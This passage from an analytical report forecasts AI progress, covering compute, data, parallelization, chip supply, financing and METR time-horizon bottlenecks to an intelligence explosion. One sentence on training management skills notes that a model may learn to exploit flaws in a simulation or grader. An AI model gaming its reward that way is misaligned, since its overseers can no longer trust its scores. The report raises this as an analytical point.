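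Other evidence suggests that tests on small models can mislead. In a 2025 study summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that pre-training software improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over five years, those rates multiply efficiency by about 8 and 98 respectively, so a team that measured progress only on small models would have missed most of it.

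This does not prove that the team needed full-size experiments. If a method saves 10% of the compute in a tiny model, 20% in one ten times larger and 30% in one a hundred times larger, three small tests are enough to show the trend. Small tests fail when a method brings no benefit until a model passes some size, or when a benefit seen in small models disappears in larger ones. Gundlach's two rates do not show how often either happens.

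The rates also help estimate what would happen if a company's compute stopped growing. Growth of 1.5-fold a year is about 44% as fast as 2.5-fold when both are measured as continuous growth. If software progress on a fixed stock of chips slowed to 44% of its earlier rate while research inputs grew as before, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 0.8. This comparison is pessimistic because even a frontier model that stopped growing would be large.

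### Better researchers and cheaper experiments

AI may choose experiments better than people do, a possibility that estimates based only on the number of researchers leave out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Making software more efficient is like adding more researchers of the same ability. If good experiments are scarce, greater capability would help more than greater efficiency.

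Suppose one in ten of a company's experiments leads to an improvement. AI with perfect judgement about which ideas will work could get the same improvements with a tenth of the compute. The company could make this tenfold gain only once, because the success rate can't rise above 100%. For further gains, AI would have to find ideas that each bring a larger improvement, or ways to test ideas with less compute.

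Some improvements need little testing. If new code produces the same result as the old code in less time, a short run can confirm it. AlphaEvolve found changes of this kind that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Halving the training time would take about 69 savings of that size, or fewer if some were much larger.

Chan and colleagues list several other ways around a shortage of compute, including research approaches that need less of it and advances that need no experiments. METR did not expect compute for experiments to become a significant bottleneck at Anthropic within a year, though it had little confidence in that judgement.

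### Training runs that take months

A company with enough chips for every experiment would still have to wait for some experiments to finish. Extra chips can do more work within each training step or run more experiments side by side, but the steps have to run in order because each adjustment to a model's numbers starts from the result of the previous one. The largest training runs can take three months or more.

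More efficient training would let a company train a better model, finish training sooner, or do some of both. If its software became 16 times as efficient, a three-month run on the same chips would produce a model with 16 times the effective compute of the old one. A run of about three weeks would produce one with four times as much, and a run of less than six days would match the old model. At 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of effective compute, the three-month run would add 18 points and the three-week run 9.

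Training time would therefore be a greater obstacle early in an acceleration than later. At the recent pace, a 16-fold gain in efficiency takes 18 months, and until then a company that shortens its runs has to accept smaller improvements from each. If efficiency kept rising, the company could have both short runs and large improvements. This assumes that a run's duration falls in line with the compute it uses, which may not hold when the remaining steps cannot be split among more chips.

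The other way to shorten the wait is to keep improving one pre-trained model, but nobody has shown how many times this can be done before the gains stop.

### Limits on working in parallel

Other work besides training also has to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at any given time. He bases his alternative to Jones's growth model on this idea.

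Trammell's example is a robot factory whose engineers want to raise its productivity. They have to identify a change, install it, test it and build on the result. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as one. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work.

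What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect on an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | It happens as the usual models predict |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technology under study | It still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster but does not keep accelerating |

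An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. But an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one, because r is estimated from periods when Trammell thinks companies were usually short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of education, so Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Developers may eventually be able to make copies differ from one another more than human colleagues do.

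*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the stricter position that new insights come one after another, so adding agents does not help with the inventions that matter most, such as new network designs. Thinking faster would still help, since an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of thinking in less than four days. The claim about insights comes from a theoretical model rather than from observing researchers, and it seems too strong, since separate teams can explore rival ideas at the same time.

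Faster thinking also leaves experiments as the main delay. If a project alternates between two weeks of thought and a two-week experiment, thinking 100 times as fast cuts each cycle from 28 days to just over 14, so the project goes only about twice as fast.

There is little direct evidence about these limits. METR has compared how much people and agents can speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model in the contest described earlier, for a given cost. Cunningham and colleagues report that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, including the cost of chips. This result comes from a single run and does not show whether the agents got in one another's way or ran out of ideas.

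### Tasks that resist automation and the addition of chip research

Some parts of research may remain slow because AI cannot do them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, the whole goes about 9 times as fast. If AI becomes infinitely fast at those tasks, the overall speed-up rises only to 10 times. If it instead does 99% of the work, still 100 times as fast as people, the overall speed-up rises to about 50 times.

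A task that people still do therefore limits progress only until AI takes it over. If the share of work left to people halved every six months, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would double every six months. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Bottlenecks in that model do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but the paper does not establish that it will.

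The model includes several fields of research, and progress in one can speed up progress in others. Better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, which would ease the shortage that software alone might not overcome. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are stronger than the diminishing returns in each field.

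Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose each 1% improvement in software raises the output of software research by 0.7% and of chip research by 0.4%, while each 1% improvement in chips raises the output of chip research by 0.5% and of software research by 0.4%. A field working alone keeps growing at the same percentage rate only if each 1% improvement raises its own research output by 1%, so software falls short by 0.3 and chips by 0.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, growth in two linked areas of research accelerates if the product of the cross-effects exceeds the product of the shortfalls. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) and the shortfalls to 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5), so the two fields together would just pass the threshold.

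In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads within six years to a "singularity", the point at which quantities in the model become infinite. In reality, growth would hit some limit first.

Automating chip research therefore weakens the claim that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, but it gives less support to the idea that an explosion would take only months. Factories still have to make the chips, and the simulated process, which takes up to six years, is much slower than the software explosion in AI 2027.

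### Experiments and company data that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be for a company to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.

Using AI labour would also make the test more informative, because companies could run ten times as many agents for an experiment, while few could multiply a team's human staff by ten. Small changes barely distinguish the rival views. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a difference that variation between teams could easily hide. Multiplying the researchers by ten raises effort 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5.

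Trammell suggests a related test of parallel work, in which larger and larger groups of agents would try to improve NanoGPT training within a fixed period. Researchers would record the group size at which extra agents mainly duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit can rise. But because NanoGPT is so small, the results might not apply to research that needs long training runs.

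Companies may already have the records needed to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. For each improvement in a new model, a company could report the size of the experiments that led it to adopt the change, as a fraction of the final training run. If that fraction has stayed roughly constant while training runs have grown, experiments have to grow with them, and compute is likely to limit a software explosion. If it has fallen steadily, researchers have been learning more from smaller tests. Companies could then check whether the fraction falls faster as AI takes over choosing experiments.

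## Whether data, chips and power run short

A company that automated its research might have to manage with the chips it already had, which AI developers have not yet had to do. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 3,000-fold every five years. Training data has also grown quickly. Forecasters base their trend lines on this period of fast growth, so a slowdown in either input would push back the dates they forecast, even without an intelligence explosion.

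### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) compares the amount of text on the public web with the amount that developers train on. It estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages, that a page holds roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token is about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, it estimates the total at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

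Only 10% to 40% of this text seemed good enough to train on, but developers can usefully train on the same text several times. If a fifth of it is usable and each piece counts four times, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens, close to the paper's central estimate.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow 40-fold in a little over four years, and one training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028. The paper's range is 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, which could bring the date forward by a year. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months.

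In September 2026 Chan and colleagues gave the same date, saying they expect the supply of new internet text to fall short after 2028 of what AI needs to keep progressing at its present pace. They cite Villalobos and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Compute figures offer a rough check. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training a model on all the public text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach the higher figure just under three years later, by about mid-2028.

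### Other sources of data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private text from social media and messaging apps could delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using people's messages would gravely violate their privacy. Paying people to write is too slow. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

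AI can produce text much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, which would match the whole usable stock in 40 days. But when developers repeatedly train models on other models' output, the results become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic text is most useful when something outside the model can separate good output from bad.

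Reinforcement learning can produce new training data when a program checks the answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Developers use the successful attempts to adjust the model and can also save them as training text for later models. When the model always solves a problem, they replace it with a harder one.

The method needs problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions. The model learns from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. In 64 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 20 tries will produce about three successes, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 will usually produce none. These attempts use no web text, so training can keep growing after the web runs out.

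### Why checking is harder in biology and management

Mathematics and code suit this method because checks are quick, cheap and accurate. Suppose a model needs feedback on 10,000 attempts. If each check takes a minute and a company runs 1,000 at once, the job takes ten minutes. If each check is a two-week cell experiment and a laboratory can run 100 at once, the job takes almost four years. Biological results also vary by chance, so the laboratory might have to repeat many experiments.

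Training a model to manage a company is even harder, because a decision to enter a new market may take years to pay off and nobody can rerun the same company with a different decision. Developers can simulate a business or have another model grade a plan, but the model being trained may learn to exploit flaws in the simulation or the grading.

Training on checkable problems would ease the data shortage more widely if the skills carried over to other work, and there is some sign that they do. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The gain covers more than one kind of problem, but most of the benchmarks in the index have answers that are easy to check, and agents still struggle with open-ended research.

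*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about the limits of scaling, suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained from pre-training. Such training could take a model from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it half the time, which would make it far more useful without teaching it anything fundamentally new. If that is how the training works, its gains will run out unless pre-training also improves. The proofs of 2026 show that the limit in mathematics, if there is one, is very high. They provide much less evidence about biology or management, where a model can't practise in the same way.

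### Chips and the frontier companies' share of them

The computing power used to train frontier models has grown faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

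Production can also jump when manufacturers clear a bottleneck. In 2025, advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory limited production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips then doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Developers have kept training compute growing faster than chip sales partly by training models for longer. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

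The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, their share would rise from 20% to about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as the world's.

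Serving customers takes chips that could otherwise be used for training and research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The following month, researchers at Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply (*AI scaling*). Such a shortage can slow research in the short run, but customers who want more AI than they can buy also give companies a reason to build more data centres and some of the money to do it.

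### A 2024 forecast compared with events

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The increase in scale from GPT-4 to such a run would be about as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study projected that electricity would be the first major constraint, followed by chips.

The study based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But the study projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and training would last three times as long. Power would then have to grow only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. The table compares the study's main figures with what has happened since, with chips counted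 in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Input | 2024 study | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Grows fourfold a year | Fivefold a year since 2020 |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | Largest sites close to 1 gigawatt in 2026 |
| Chips | Enough for a training run on 100 million by 2030 | About 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, after the stock tripled in a year |

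Power has held companies back less than the study suggested it might. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, starting from 1 gigawatt at the end of 2026, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in late 2028. The study also implied that the largest company might have about 10 gigawatts across all its US sites by 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027.

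The forecast for training runs is still plausible but depends on fast growth continuing. It calls for a run 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If runs grow fourfold a year from mid-2025, they would reach that size in late 2029, but at 2.5-fold a year it would take until early 2032. The study largely left open whether anyone would pay for such growth, and by 2026 money was causing visible strain.

### Who pays for the chips

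The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast of 2026 capital spending on AI rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. By October, according to Fortune, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on all capital projects that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

Capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew about 23%. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March. By late October the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to a later report in The Next Web. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* noted that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon has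 sold bonds.

Lenders have filled the gap so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Companies set up for the purpose borrow the money, buy chips or build data centres to rent out, and repay lenders from the rent. Broadcom and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the rent stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

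Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case is good evidence that investors will lend against future revenue, but it dates from a boom. The guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also depend on demand for AI, so a fall in demand could weaken them and the borrowers at the same time.

If compute has to keep quadrupling every year, the spending required becomes implausible within a few years. Suppose AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and the frontier companies can no longer increase their share of the chips. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so spending would have to grow almost 2.7-fold a year, reaching about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

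Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that the slowdown would come sooner. It argued that investors would build in steps, waiting to see what each system earned, and that larger projects would take longer to finish. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The 50% rise in spending forecasts between January and July 2026 suggests that companies are not yet that cautious.

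### What slower compute growth does to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizon. Becker works at METR. In their model, training compute makes the next model more capable, and compute for experiments improves the software, which makes training compute go further. A slowdown in compute therefore reduces progress in both ways:

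future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are continuous growth rates. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. A fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year is slightly less than a halving, because it leaves 57% of the continuous rate.

They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, across about a 10,000-fold range. The rise flattened somewhat at the top of that range, and if that is real, the delays would be longer.

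Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date of a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. More demanding targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

Those dates are too late for the current trend because they are based on horizons doubling every seven months. The table below applies the same reasoning to METR's November 2026 figures, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. It assumes growth halves at the start of 2028 and 80% success requires two more doublings than 50%.

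| Target | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | September 2027 | September 2027 | None |
| One working year, 50% success | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2029 | 9 months |
| One working year, 80% success | Spring 2029 | September 2030 | 16 months |
| A hundred working years, 50% success | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2033 | 33 months |

The model may overestimate even these delays, because recent progress has depended less on compute than it implies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If better training methods or AI's own research caused it, some of the speedup could continue even if growth in the chip supply slowed.

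The possibility of a shortage is therefore a weak argument against advanced AI arriving in 2027 or 2028, because much of the compute for those years is already under construction. Epoch AI lists a Google site due to reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027 and a Meta site due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. The argument is stronger against forecasts for the 2030s that assume compute will keep growing at its recent rate.

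A shortage of new chips also does not rule out a software intelligence explosion, which would run on existing chips. Whether existing chips would be enough depends on how large useful experiments have to be. Whitfill and colleagues cannot settle that question, because their model assumes that no such explosion happens. A shortage would be a bigger obstacle to the slower kind of acceleration, in which AI improves chips as well as software, because that depends on factories and investment continuing to grow.

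If AI has not automated research by the time compute growth slows, doing so could take much longer. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Repeating the six years of scaling that followed ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would now grow only 1.5- to 1.7-fold. This is a pessimistic assumption, because better chips would provide roughly that much growth even if spending stayed flat. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for current trends to continue until 2030, though a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt them.

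Even a milder slowdown would make automated research less likely to arrive in any given year of the 2030s than in the years just before that one. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder follows this pattern, with a long tail of later dates.
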